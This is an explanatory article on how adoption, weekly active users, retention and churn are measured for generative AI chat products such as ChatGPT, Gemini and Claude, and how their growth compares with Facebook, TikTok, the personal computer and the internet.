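# User retention and adoption of generative AI products compared with earlier consumer technologies

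## What adoption, retention and churn measure

Generative AI chat products answer typed or spoken requests with newly composed text, code or images. The best known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022. Its rivals include Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. ChatGPT at first answered questions in ordinary language, and OpenAI has since added web search, tools for creating and editing files, and connections to other services, such as the grocery company Instacart. According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, an OpenAI manager put ChatGPT at 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026.

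Having a billion users does not by itself show that people value a product. They may be regular users or a stream of newcomers who each try it for a week and leave. Some may have the product only because their employer bought it or because it was added to software they already had. Distinguishing these cases takes several measures.

The *adoption rate* is the share of a population that uses a technology, according to a stated test. If 30 of 100 people in a village have ever tried a chatbot, the village's rate on the "ever used" test is 30%. The rate depends heavily on the test. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), whose Adoption Monitor gathers several surveys, estimated that 62% of people in the United States used generative AI at work or in their personal lives in May 2026. Nearly 90% of users reported using it weekly, and about a quarter daily. If those shares apply to the whole 62%,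 American adoption is 62% by the loosest test, about 55% by a weekly test and about 15% by a daily one.

*Weekly active users* are the people or accounts that used a product at least once in the past seven days. Daily and monthly active users are counted the same way over a day or a month. Someone who asks ChatGPT one question every Sunday is a weekly active user all year but a daily active user only on Sundays. Dividing daily by monthly active users gives the *daily-to-monthly ratio*, a rough measure of habit. If all of a product's users came every Sunday and on no other day, the ratio would average one in seven. *Intensity* is how much an active user uses the product, measured in messages, days or hours. A weekly active user might send two messages a week or two hundred.

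A *cohort* is all the users who started in the same period, such as everyone who opened an account in March. Its *retention curve* shows the share still active, or still paying, at each later date. If 100 people joined in March, and 50 of them were active in April and 30 in May, the curve runs 100%, 50%, 30%. *Churn* is the share of users or subscribers who leave in a given period, so this cohort's churn between April and May was 40%, or 20 people out of 50. Sometimes former users come back and the curve rises after falling, which investors call a *smiling curve*.

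Adoption measures how much of a population uses a technology, while active-user counts measure use of one product. A student who moves from ChatGPT to Gemini doesn't change the adoption rate, although OpenAI loses a user and Google gains one. A student who uses both counts as one adopter and two active users. Converting accounts into a population share therefore requires assuming that each account belongs to a different person. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by people who worked for OpenAI, reported that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted the product by July 2025. OpenAI's count at the time was 700 million weekly active users.

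### How sign-ups and retention add up to active users

On any date, a product's active users are whoever remains of each past cohort:

active users now = the sum, over all past cohorts, of (cohort size × share retained at that age)

Write N(t) for the number of people who sign up in month t, and r(a) for the share of a cohort still active a months after joining. Then

A(t) = N(t)·r(0) + N(t−1)·r(1) + N(t−2)·r(2) + …

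Suppose a product gains 100 sign-ups every month. All of them are active in the month they join, 50% a month later, 30% the month after that, and 20% from then on. In the twelfth month, the newest cohort supplies 100 active users, the two before it supply 50 and 30, and the nine older ones supply 20 each, for a total of 360 active users out of 1,200 sign-ups.

Another product starts the same way but loses every user after their third month. It reaches 180 active users in month three and stays there, because each month 100 new users replace 100 who leave. If sign-ups grow by 20% a month from month 13, perhaps because of advertising, active users also grow by 20% a month after a two-month lag, even though nobody stays past their third month.

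| Product | Active in month 3 | Active in month 12 | Active in month 24 | Growth in month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 sign-ups a month, 20% stay for good | 180 | 360 | 600 | 3.4% |
| 100 sign-ups a month, nobody stays past the third month | 180 | 180 | 180 | 0% |
| Nobody stays past the third month, sign-ups grow 20% a month from month 13 | 180 | 180 | 1,449 | 20% |

User growth alone is no evidence of retention. If every cohort is 20% larger than the one before it, every term in the sum grows 20% a month, and so does the total, whatever the values of r. Retention changes only the number of active users per new sign-up. At a steady 20% monthly growth, that number settles at about 2.3 for the product that keeps a fifth of its users and about 1.6 for the one that eventually loses them all. An outsider who sees only the two totals cannot tell which is which. The difference appears when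 sign-ups run out, as they must in a finite population. The first product keeps a fifth of everyone who ever joined, while the second has no active users by the third month without sign-ups.

Overall churn can mislead in the opposite direction. Between months 12 and 13, the product with loyal users loses 80 of its 360 active users, or 22%, which looks alarming. But all 80 joined within the previous three months, and no one who stays longer than that ever leaves. Only tracking each cohort separately shows this.

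Retention also depends on when a company starts counting. Rodriguez and Immerman (2025), in *Retention Is All You Need*, argue that AI products attract "AI tourists", people who sign up and leave after a couple of months, and that companies should measure retention from month three. The product with loyal users has a twelve-month retention of 20% counted from sign-up and 100% counted from month three. Starting at month three is reasonable for a company that wants to know whether its settled customers stay, but it leaves out the four in five who left, whom the company may have paid to attract. Rodriguez and Immerman would track that cost separately, as spending per customer retained at month three. They are partners at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and so have an interest in the higher figure.

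A flat retention curve doesn't prove that people value a product, since they can stay for reasons other than liking it. *Chosen use* is use that a person seeks out and could stop without losing anything but the product. *Default use* occurs because a company added an AI feature to a product the person already used. *Required use* is use that an employer or institution orders, measures or rewards. Default and required use together make up *forced adoption*, which can keep retention high even among people who never chose to use the AI. Contracts can have the same effect. Rodriguez and Immerman warn that customers on annual terms are locked in, and advise companies to watch how much those customers use the product.

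### Where the figures come from

Only the company that runs a product has records of all its accounts, so most totals come from company announcements. The company also sells the product, and it chooses which definition to use and when to announce a total. In July 2026 OpenAI wrote that its models "now reach more than one billion active users", as quoted by CTV News. OpenAI gave no period for that figure and counted users of its models, whereas its February total of 900 million was for weekly users. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) described ChatGPT as still on the verge of a billion weekly users, citing internal figures reported by The Information. The two statements can both be true, because a product's monthly count is always at least as large as its weekly count.

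Company filings face a higher standard. In its *Commission Guidance on Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition* (2020), the US Securities and Exchange Commission says that a company reporting a metric such as daily or monthly active users should normally define it and explain how it is calculated, why it is useful to investors, and how managers use it. If the company changes its method, it should consider disclosing what changed and how much the numbers moved. The guidance applies to the management discussion in filings, not to blog posts or press briefings.

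Even careful user counts depend heavily on judgement. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter of 2026 reports daily active people, meaning unique people who visited at least one of Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. To estimate how many people are behind the accounts, Meta uses models that match accounts by signals such as device information, IP addresses and user names, and its staff calibrate the models against user surveys. Meta puts the error at about 3% of its worldwide total. In late 2025 it estimated that fewer than 5% of its daily active people consisted solely of accounts that break its rules, such as bots and spam. That estimate was higher than before, which Meta attributes to a change of method. The company also acknowledges that its methods have at times produced more users than outside estimates of the whole reachable online population.

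Server logs are the best source for retention and intensity because they hold a dated entry for every visit or message. A researcher with access can build cohorts and choose the definition of "active". But logs record accounts or browsers rather than people, so someone who opens a chatbot without logging in, on a phone and then on a laptop, can be counted twice. *Measuring user interactions with websites* (Jansen, Jung and Salminen, 2022) points out that site-based tools count cookies, the small files a site leaves in a browser, and that bots can inflate the result.

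Measures of use depend on which records a dataset keeps as well as on how use is logged. *How Organizations Use AI (2026)* follows organisations that took up ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that OpenAI sells to organisations, between January 2024 and March 2026. It records zero use for weeks in which an organisation had an active workspace but nobody used it. Without those zeros, companies that bought licences and never used them would drop out of the average, which would then overstate use among buyers. The data exclude employees' personal accounts, so an organisation can appear idle while its staff use chatbots through those accounts. Organisations also leave the panel when their workspace is no longer active, so an average for the second year after purchase covers only the customers who did not cancel.

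People without access to a product's logs often use website traffic estimates sold by firms such as Similarweb and Semrush. Similarweb combines browsing data from a panel of people with partner data, public data and statistical modelling. Jansen and colleagues compared its figures with those from Google Analytics, a tool that site owners install themselves, over a year for 86 websites in 26 countries. Similarweb's figures averaged 19.4% lower for visits, 38.7% lower for unique visitors (the measure closest to a count of users) and 56.2% higher for visit length. The sites ranked in much the same order in both.

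Evidence from the Czech Republic casts doubt on Jansen and colleagues' view that the differences are systematic enough for an analyst to convert one set of numbers into the other. *The Web unpacked (2024)* cites a comparison of Similarweb with NetMonitor, a Czech measurement service, in which monthly visits to 485 sites differed by about 42% on average. Jansen and colleagues report that Similarweb's figures there were too high. Because the direction of the error depends on the comparison service, a single correction factor won't work. Site rankings also agreed closely in the Czech data, with a correlation of 96%, so traffic estimates are better for ranking chatbots by visitors than for counting those visitors. They can also miss use in phone apps. The ChatGPT retention curve that Rodriguez and Immerman publish covers only web activity, as they acknowledge.

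Sudden changes are even harder to measure. In *Do Third-Party Web Traffic Estimates Preserve Causal Variation?*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) studied outages at Google and then Bing on two days in May 2024. The outages should have immediately reduced the visits each search engine sent to other sites, but Similarweb's data for 7,791 busy websites had no clear same-day response to either. One possible cause is smoothing. In their simplified model, the reported figure is (1 − λ) times true traffic plus λ times a path built from past traffic, where λ is the weight on the past. With λ at one half, a chatbot that lost 40% of its visits overnight would at first appear to lose about 20%. If the loss lasted, the rest would appear over the following weeks and look like a gradual decline. Changes in other traffic sources may also affect the estimate for one source, which can turn a rise into a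 reported fall. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan conclude that such data are better suited to description and benchmarking than to measuring cause and effect.

Data firms run panels that track the card payments or e-mailed receipts of a fixed group of consumers. These panels show the month in which a subscriber first paid and the month in which payments stopped, which is close to a direct measure of paid churn. They do not record free use. The Chinese news site DoNews (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying users among its more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, so roughly eleven in twelve users would be absent from any card panel. The panels also miss subscriptions that employers pay for by invoice, and a person who switches to a new card can look like one who cancelled.

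Surveys are the only one of these sources that starts with a sample of people, so they are the natural choice for measuring adoption rates. A survey can cover every chatbot at once and include people who use none. But its results depend on what respondents know and will admit. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that people may not think of built-in tools such as autocomplete as generative AI, so surveys tend to miss use of those tools. Survey results also conflict on use at work. One recent series shows adoption falling, while Gallup's and another by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming show it rising towards 50%.

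Embarrassment may explain part of the disagreement between estimates of AI use, which *Underreporting of AI use* notes can differ by up to 40 percentage points within the same setting. Its researchers asked 338 university students about their own use and their peers', on the theory that people report frowned-upon behaviour more freely when it is someone else's. Reported use was about 30 points higher for peers. The American public broadcaster KQED noted that students may be understating their own use, overestimating everybody else's, or both, so the gap is not a measure of under-reporting.

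*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI (2026)* provides a more direct check of self-reported use. Researchers allowed a randomly chosen group of students to use AI for a learning task and gave them ChatGPT accounts. Permission raised AI use by 65.9 percentage points according to account activity and by 60.9 points according to the students. This five-point error is small compared with 30 or 40 points. The students' reports were probably more accurate because the task was recent and they had little reason to hide use that the researchers had explicitly allowed.

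People are much less accurate when reporting what they use AI for. In *LLMs as Oracles (2026)*, 52 people described their habits and then donated their chat histories. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent kind of use, and participants tended to underestimate how often they asked the chatbot subjective, personal questions. Message counts from logs can overstate intensity of use even when every entry is accurate. The students' ChatGPT records, for example, contained many messages such as "yes" and "sure", which the students are unlikely to have reported as separate uses.

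## How quickly AI chat products gained users

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview" and expected little of it. Some employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an account that the software developer Willison (2023) quoted on his blog. Chatterji and colleagues report that it had more than one million registered users by 5 December. That figure counts everyone who had opened an account, whether or not they came back, while ChatGPT's later milestones count active users, first monthly and then weekly.

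### The two 100 million milestones

Press reports give two dates for ChatGPT reaching 100 million users, January 2023 and November 2023. The January date comes from analysts at the investment bank UBS, who used Similarweb traffic estimates to put ChatGPT at 100 million monthly active users that month, according to Hu's Reuters report, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). Wodecki (2023), in *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says*, gives the estimate as 123 million unique visitors, up 116% from the month before. That implies 57 million for December, which matches the UBS figure in *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023), a note from ITIF, an American technology policy institute.

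UBS had no access to OpenAI's records, and two people with knowledge of the figures gave The New York Times much lower numbers. They said ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day two months after its debut. UBS estimated 13 million different visitors a day, who would make at least 13 million visits, so either one source was wrong or the two defined a visit differently. Willison thought the newspaper's figure much more reliable, because UBS relied on Similarweb, which estimates traffic partly from browser extensions. If he was right, UBS's monthly total was about four times too high, a much bigger error than the average gaps that Jansen and colleagues found between Similarweb and Google Analytics.

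OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the company's developer conference on 6 November 2023 that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly active users, according to Brady (2023), in *ChatGPT hits 100 million weekly users, introduces tailored AI apps*. This is a stricter measure than the monthly one UBS used for January. If every January visitor had come in only one week of the month, UBS's 100 million monthly users would have averaged about 23 million a week. The two figures are therefore consistent with fast growth between January and November.

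ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users by November 2023, so it must have had at least that many monthly users. It reached 100 million monthly users two months after launch if the UBS estimate is right, and in at most eleven months if it isn't. According to Hu, TikTok took about nine months and Instagram two and a half years. ChatGPT was clearly faster than Instagram, but whether it was faster than TikTok depends on the UBS estimate.

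### From 100 million to 1.2 billion weekly users

After November 2023 OpenAI mostly announced weekly totals, which makes it possible to calculate how fast they grew. If a total rises from N₁ to N₂ in t months, its doubling time is

t × ln 2 ÷ ln(N₂ ÷ N₁)

ChatGPT grew from 500 million weekly users in March 2025 to 700 million four months later. At that rate, its user count would double in about eight months (4 × ln 2 ÷ ln 1.4). The table gives the doubling time for each pair of successive totals.

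| Date | Weekly active users | Doubling time since the previous row | Users added per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | | |
| August 2024 | 200 million | 10 months | 10 million |
| November 2024 | almost 350 million | 4 months | 50 million |
| March 2025 | 500 million | 8 months | 40 million |
| July 2025 | 700 million | 8 months | 50 million |
| February 2026 | 900 million | 19 months | 30 million |
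| August 2026 | 1 billion | 3 years | 20 million |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | 6 months | more than 100 million |

The first doubling was slow. OpenAI announced more than 200 million weekly users in August 2024 (Willison, 2024). Big Technology's *Boom Times For ChatGPT*, which used Similarweb data, reported that usage had been stagnant for months early that year, so much of the increase probably came after the spring. The four-month doubling time calculated from August to November 2024 is likely too short, because OpenAI's August figure was a rounded minimum and the November figure comes from a different source, Chatterji and colleagues. Their own totals imply a doubling time of about seven months between November 2023 and November 2024.

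ChatGPT's user base grew fastest, year over year, around the middle of 2025. That summer OpenAI said that weekly users had more than quadrupled in a year to 700 million, compared with growth of 2.5 times the year before (Samaa TV, *ChatGPT hits 700M weekly users, over 4x from last year*). Growth then slowed, and OpenAI missed its goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, which Palazzolo and Woo reported from internal figures in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target*. In late February 2026 it announced 900 million (Malik, 2026, *ChatGPT reaches 900M weekly active users*). PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* attributes the slowdown in autumn 2025 to a user backlash against GPT-5, OpenAI's new model at the time, and to stronger competition.

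The date when OpenAI reached a billion users depends on which products and what period are counted. According to an AFP report carried by CTV News, OpenAI claimed a billion active users on 31 July 2026 without specifying a period. That figure included Codex, its programming tool, and ChatGPT Work, which connects to other applications. *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*, from The News in Data, dates the weekly milestone to August, with reports ranging from 6 August to a mid-August count that OpenAI later confirmed. In *The Work Now Within Reach*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), wrote on 8 September that the company's products together had more than a billion weekly active users.

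Later in September, at its developer conference, OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly users, about the same total that DoNews reported in December. A gain of 200 million in under two months would be the fastest in ChatGPT's history. Counting users of Codex and ChatGPT Work would explain less than a fifth of the gain, even if none of them also used ordinary ChatGPT. Those two products had just over 35 million weekly users in late September, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景*.

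Round numbers announced at irregular dates exaggerate short swings, though, so growth over a longer period is more informative. From July 2025 to September 2026, ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 700 million to 1.2 billion, a doubling time of 18 months. Sensor Tower, a firm that sells estimates of app use, separately estimated that the ChatGPT app grew 62% in the year to May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Hits 1 Billion Users Faster Than Any App in History*. That is a doubling time of 17 months. On either measure, ChatGPT was growing less than half as fast as in mid-2025, from a much larger base.

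The series changes definition once. Chatterji and colleagues count only logged-in users for November 2023 and November 2024, but their 700 million for July 2025 also includes people without accounts, whom OpenAI first allowed to use ChatGPT in April 2024. It is unclear when OpenAI began including these people in its public totals, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. The change probably has little effect on the long-run growth rate, because Chatterji and colleagues describe logged-out users as a minority. If logged-out users made up a fifth of the 700 million, the doubling time between November 2023 and July 2025 would be 8.4 months instead of 7.4. The distortion could be larger within a single row of the table. OpenAI has a commercial reason to prefer the wider count, since it has used the 1.2 billion figure in its pitch to advertisers.

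### Rival products

The Gemini app from Google, ChatGPT's closest rival, had 650 million monthly users in October 2025, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'Gemini Is Our Fastest-Growing Product Ever'*. It had 950 million by 22 July 2026 and more than a billion by 11 August, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Its Gemini App Passed One Billion Monthly Users*. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced a gain of 350 million in a year to more than a billion. That implies a doubling time of about 19 months, close to ChatGPT's over roughly the same period.

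Google's 1 billion users are counted monthly and OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly, so the gap between them is wider than it looks. Sensor Tower measures monthly users of both products with the same method. The News in Data quotes its May 2026 estimates of about 1.1 billion for ChatGPT and 662 million for Gemini. Google announced 900 million for Gemini that month, more than a third above the estimate. Part of the difference may come from use that Sensor Tower cannot measure. Google may also count users more broadly, for example by including people who open Gemini through other Google software.

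Meta AI, the assistant in WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, reached a billion monthly users by Meta's count in May 2025, but Meta has not updated the total since. Grok had 117 million monthly users in March 2026, according to a stock-market filing by its owner, SpaceX. SpaceX doesn't explain in the filing how it counts people who use Grok inside the social network X. Anthropic publishes no total for Claude, and outside estimates are hard to reconcile. The News in Data quotes Sensor Tower's figure of about 245 million monthly users in May 2026, while PYMNTS cites a figure of 56 million from the same firm for Claude's app. The larger number may include people who use Claude's website. Similarweb's estimates for the mobile app rise from 9 million in August 2025 to 157 million a year later. Claude was growing faster than ChatGPT in percentage terms, though from a very small base.

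Adding these totals would count many people several times. Reuters' *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time* (2026) gives some indication of the overlap, reporting that American ChatGPT users who installed Claude in early 2026 spent only 5% less time on ChatGPT a month later than their average over the previous eight months. Most of them used Claude alongside ChatGPT rather than switching to it.

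### Time to a billion users

The News in Data also calculated how long each product took to reach a billion users after launch. The table includes a second starting date for Facebook.

| Product | Count starts | Months to a billion | Users counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | September 2023 | 20 | monthly |
| Gemini | March 2023, under its earlier name, Bard | 41 | monthly |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | 44 | weekly |
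| TikTok | September 2017, international app | 49 | monthly |
| Facebook | September 2006, open to the public | 72 | monthly |
| Instagram | October 2010 | 92 | monthly |
| Facebook | February 2004, Harvard students only | 103 | monthly |

Facebook appears twice because news reports disagree about how long it took to reach a billion monthly users. AFP wrote in July 2026 that it took six years after launch, while The News in Data gives eight and a half. Both figures are consistent with Facebook reaching a billion in September 2012, which was 103 months after February 2004, when only Harvard students could join. AFP gives no starting date, but it probably counts from September 2006, when Facebook opened to anyone aged 13 or over with an e-mail address.

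The later date is fairer to compare with ChatGPT, which was open to the public from its first day. Even then, ChatGPT reached a billion users more than two years faster. The real gap is wider, because ChatGPT's billion were weekly users.

Weekly counting also affects the comparison with Gemini, which seems to have reached a billion users three months faster than ChatGPT. Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT's app passed a billion monthly users in May 2026, about 42 months after ChatGPT first appeared. (Reuters gives "roughly three years", apparently counting from the launch of the mobile app in 2023.) ChatGPT may have passed a billion monthly users by February, when it already had 900 million weekly users, but OpenAI did not publish a monthly total. If both products are counted monthly, ChatGPT probably reached a billion at about the same age as Gemini, or younger.

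Among the older apps, TikTok came closest to ChatGPT's pace of growth. In *How TikTok Outpaced Instagram in Rise to 1 Billion Users*, Yurieff calculated from company statements and court papers that TikTok took four years from its 2017 launch to reach 1 billion users. The News in Data found that TikTok was ahead of ChatGPT at the same age for about the first two and a half years, but it compared TikTok's monthly users with ChatGPT's weekly ones. TikTok's curve also includes users who came from Musical.ly, which it absorbed in August 2018. PYMNTS, citing Sensor Tower, puts TikTok among a group of apps that took five to eight years. Sensor Tower may have counted from an earlier date, since Douyin, the Chinese version of the app, is older than TikTok.

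Registrations grow faster than any of these active-user totals. Meta's social network Threads had 100 million sign-ups within five days of its launch in July 2023, according to Mark Zuckerberg, compared with one million for ChatGPT in its first five days. But people could join Threads with their existing Instagram accounts, and many soon stopped using it. Instagram's early figures are also partly registrations, so it may have taken longer to reach 100 million active users than the two and a half years in the UBS comparison.

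### Why ChatGPT grew so fast

ChatGPT was free from the start. OpenAI introduced a $20 monthly subscription only in February 2023, and advertising now helps pay for the free version, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*. Being free explains why ChatGPT spread faster than products people have to buy, but not why it outpaced other free services such as Instagram and TikTok. ChatGPT was at a disadvantage to those services because each answer takes a substantial amount of computing. In early 2023 its servers often overloaded and many free users couldn't get in at busy times, so the early totals probably understate how many people wanted to use it.

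People also needed no new equipment to use ChatGPT. It began as a website that worked in any browser, and smartphones and app stores were already widespread when its mobile app arrived in 2023. Facebook launched three years before the iPhone, and Instagram launched in 2010, when far fewer people owned smartphones, so both had far fewer potential users. Facebook's billion users in 2012 were a much larger share of the people then online than ChatGPT's billion users were in 2026. The number of months a product took to reach a billion users shows how fast it grew, but comparing how much of their potential audience products reached would require dividing their users by the number of people online at the time.

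The large online population also helps explain where ChatGPT's recent users come from. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that since July 2023 weekly users have grown proportionally fastest in Africa and Asia, and in countries with lower scores on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. This growth started from a low base, so it doesn't show that most users live in these places. OpenAI links it to ChatGPT's free version and low-cost Go subscription. The company counts people as active only if they sent a message in the previous seven days, a stricter test than opening the site.

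Press coverage and word of mouth brought ChatGPT many of the users that other products gain through advertising. In January 2023, 64% of desktop visits to ChatGPT came from people who went straight to the site, for instance by typing its address, and 22% came from links on other sites, according to Similarweb figures that Wodecki quotes. Display advertising contributed very little. This pattern fits a product that people had read about or heard of from friends. UBS's estimate also became a news story, which must have led more people to try ChatGPT. Such publicity also attracts people who are only curious, and comparing products at the same age, a year or more after launch, removes some of that effect.

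ChatGPT was useful to its first user, whereas a social network is of little use until a person's friends have joined. That may explain part of ChatGPT's early lead over Facebook and Instagram. Having friends on the service matters less for TikTok, which shows people videos by strangers.

Google and Meta could offer Gemini and Meta AI to people who already used Android phones or WhatsApp. The time these chatbots took to reach a billion users therefore partly reflects the reach of those older products. ChatGPT had no such base, so its growth is a better test of how quickly people will seek out a chatbot.

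## Adoption compared with the computer, the internet and older technologies

Adoption rates give a fairer comparison than user totals because far more people were online when ChatGPT launched than when Facebook did. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) compares US adoption rates for generative AI, the personal computer and the internet. Walmart's foundation paid for part of the paper's survey.

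### How the study worked

The data come from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 that has run since 2020. Qualtrics, a commercial survey company, sends the questionnaire to members of its panel, about 15 million people who answer surveys for small payments. Because the panel is not a random sample of the country, Qualtrics invites people in proportions that match the population on traits such as sex, age, education and household income, and the economists weight the answers to match employment and occupation too. They also drop anyone who finishes in less than half the median time. The August and November 2024 waves produced just over 10,000 responses.

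Bick and colleagues modelled the survey on the Current Population Survey, the monthly government survey used to calculate the official unemployment rate. In October 1984 its interviewers began asking workers whether they used a computer for their job, and also asked about computer use at home. They repeated both questions five times up to 2003, and between 2001 and 2009 they also asked about internet use at any location. Bick and colleagues kept the same form for AI, asking "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and, separately, about use outside the job. Respondents first read a definition that named ChatGPT, Gemini and the image generator Midjourney as examples. About a quarter had never heard of generative AI, so they skipped the remaining questions and count as non-users.

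The government questions on the internet began too late to cover its first years, so for those years Bick and colleagues used estimates from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. These estimates combine data from regulators and internet providers and cover people of all ages. They agree closely with the government survey in the years when both exist.

To compare technologies of different ages, the economists measured time from each one's first mass-market product. For the PC they chose August 1981, when IBM released the first computer to sell more than a million units. For the internet they chose April 1995, when the National Science Foundation retired its publicly funded network, allowing commercial traffic. For generative AI they chose November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. They picked these dates partly by asking ChatGPT what the first mass-market product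 was for each technology.

### What Bick, Blandin and Deming found

The table gives the results from the February 2025 version of the paper. The government first asked about computers in 1984, so the PC's earliest figure is for its third year.

| Share of US adults aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI after two years | PC after three years | Internet after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use | 40% | 20% | 20% (all ages) |
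| Use at work (employed people) | 27% | 25% | no separate figure |
| Use outside work | 34% | 5% | no separate figure |

Overall adoption of generative AI was about twice that of either the PC or the internet, and nearly all of its lead over the PC came from use outside work. The internet took about five years to reach a similar level and the PC about twelve, according to the St. Louis Fed's 2024 blog post *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*.

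*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* changed its comparison with the PC and the internet as it was revised. The September 2024 abstract described American adoption as faster than that of both technologies. By February 2025, the paper described overall adoption as faster than both, but work adoption as only "as fast as" the PC's. The October 2025 revision raised the overall rate from nearly 40% to 45% and kept "as fast as" for work. The final version, published in *Management Science* in 2026, has the same 45% but describes work adoption as "faster than" the PC's.

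Both the 40% and the 45% describe late 2024, so new users cannot explain the difference. The August 2024 estimate changed in the same way. The economists first reported it as 39.4%, but *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* reports that adoption rose 10 points in a year to 54.6% in August 2025, which implies 44.6% for August 2024. They must have re-estimated the same interviews. Subtracting 39.4% from 54.6% gives a rise of 15 points in a year, while the consistent series gives 10.

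The change from "as fast as" to "faster" matters less than it might seem, because even the first estimates put AI slightly ahead at work, with 27% after two years against 25% for the PC after three. The revised series widens that lead. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, gives figures from the revised series that imply 31% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2024.

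Online panels may attract people who are comfortable with technology and so overstate adoption. To check for this, Bick and colleagues put their questions in a different online survey in December 2024, where 40.7% of respondents used generative AI. They also compared their figures with a Pew Research Center survey that sampled postal addresses and included people without internet access. Pew found that 27% of adults aged 18 to 64 had ever used ChatGPT in February 2024, against 29% in Bick and colleagues' survey about half a year later. These checks supported the original estimate of about 40%, but the revised estimate of 45% is about four points above the other online panel's result.

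### Adoption since 2024

Overall adoption reached 60.8% in August 2026, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. That was six points more than a year earlier, compared with a ten-point gain the year before. Generative AI took less than four years to reach 60%, while the internet took about seven years from its 1995 start. The PC had reached only 66% after 20 years.

Use at work is less steady. According to tracker data reported in Nordqvist (2026), *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work*, it rose from 40.7% of employed people in November 2025 to 45.2% in May 2026. It then fell to 40.5% in August. With about 3,500 employed respondents in a wave, chance alone would seldom move the figure by more than two or three points between waves, so a fall of nearly five is probably not just noise. August may be a low month for work use, because Allen found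 that the series grew fastest between August and November 2025, but in 2024 the first estimates were higher in August than in November. According to the tracker's summary, AI reached "~44%" at work in a third of the time PCs took, which doesn't match the August figure beside it.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab compared three surveys of AI use at work and found use still rising in two, including Bick and colleagues'. With the August figure, two of the three now include a recent decline. Over roughly the same months, however, the share of American adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, according to Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months*, which uses polling by the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos.

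Surveys of AI adoption give very different figures, mostly because they count different things. Allen compared three surveys from late 2025. In a Census Bureau survey, about 18% of firms used AI. In a survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, firms that used AI employed 78% of the workforce. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers used generative AI themselves. All three figures can be right. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers. If all of them adopted AI and no other firm did, adoption would be 0.9% counted by firm and 56% counted by workforce.

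The surveys also use different questions. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", which would miss an office that used it for e-mail. Allen considers the Real-Time Population Survey the best of the three for the share of workers who use generative AI, and the executives' survey a good upper limit on how many have access to it at work. The 1984 PC figures came from asking individuals, so neither company survey is comparable with them.

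### Moving the start dates

Comparisons by years since launch depend on which launch counts. OpenAI gave selected software developers access to GPT-3, an earlier language model, in June 2020. Counting from then, the technology was more than four years old in late 2024. Internet adoption rose from about 20% in its second year to about 40% in its fifth, so a straight-line estimate puts it at about 35% at the same age, which reduces AI's lead from 20 points to 5.

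Moving the internet's start back, by contrast, widens AI's lead. The Mosaic browser made the web easy to use in 1993. If that is the start, the internet's second year is 1995, when about 9% of Americans were online. The table shows AI's lead under each choice, using the original estimate of 40% for late 2024. With the revised 45%, every lead is five points larger.

| AI clock starts | Compared with | AI's age in late 2024 | Older technology at that age | AI's lead |
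|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Internet from April 1995 | 2 years | 20% | 20 points |
| GPT-3, June 2020 | Internet from April 1995 | just over 4 years | about 35% | 5 points |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Internet from 1993 | 2 years | about 9% | 31 points |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | PC from August 1981 | 2 years | 20% at most | at least 20 points |
| GPT-3, June 2020 | PC from August 1981 | just over 4 years | about 23% | 17 points |

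GPT-3's release is a poor match for the start dates Bick and colleagues chose for the older technologies, because the public could not simply sign up and use the model. Dating every technology from when outsiders first had access would also move the internet's start to well before 1995 and the PC's to 1977 or earlier. Three popular computers, the Apple II, the Commodore PET and the TRS-80, went on sale in 1977. Counting from that year, the PC took seven years to reach 20% adoption.

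Generative AI's lead over the internet would disappear only if its start date were moved back to around 2019, using the revised estimate. Its lead over the PC would disappear only with a start date of about 2012. The choice of date can therefore make AI's lead over the internet look small, but generative AI spread faster than the PC on any plausible date.

### Cost, devices and what counts as use

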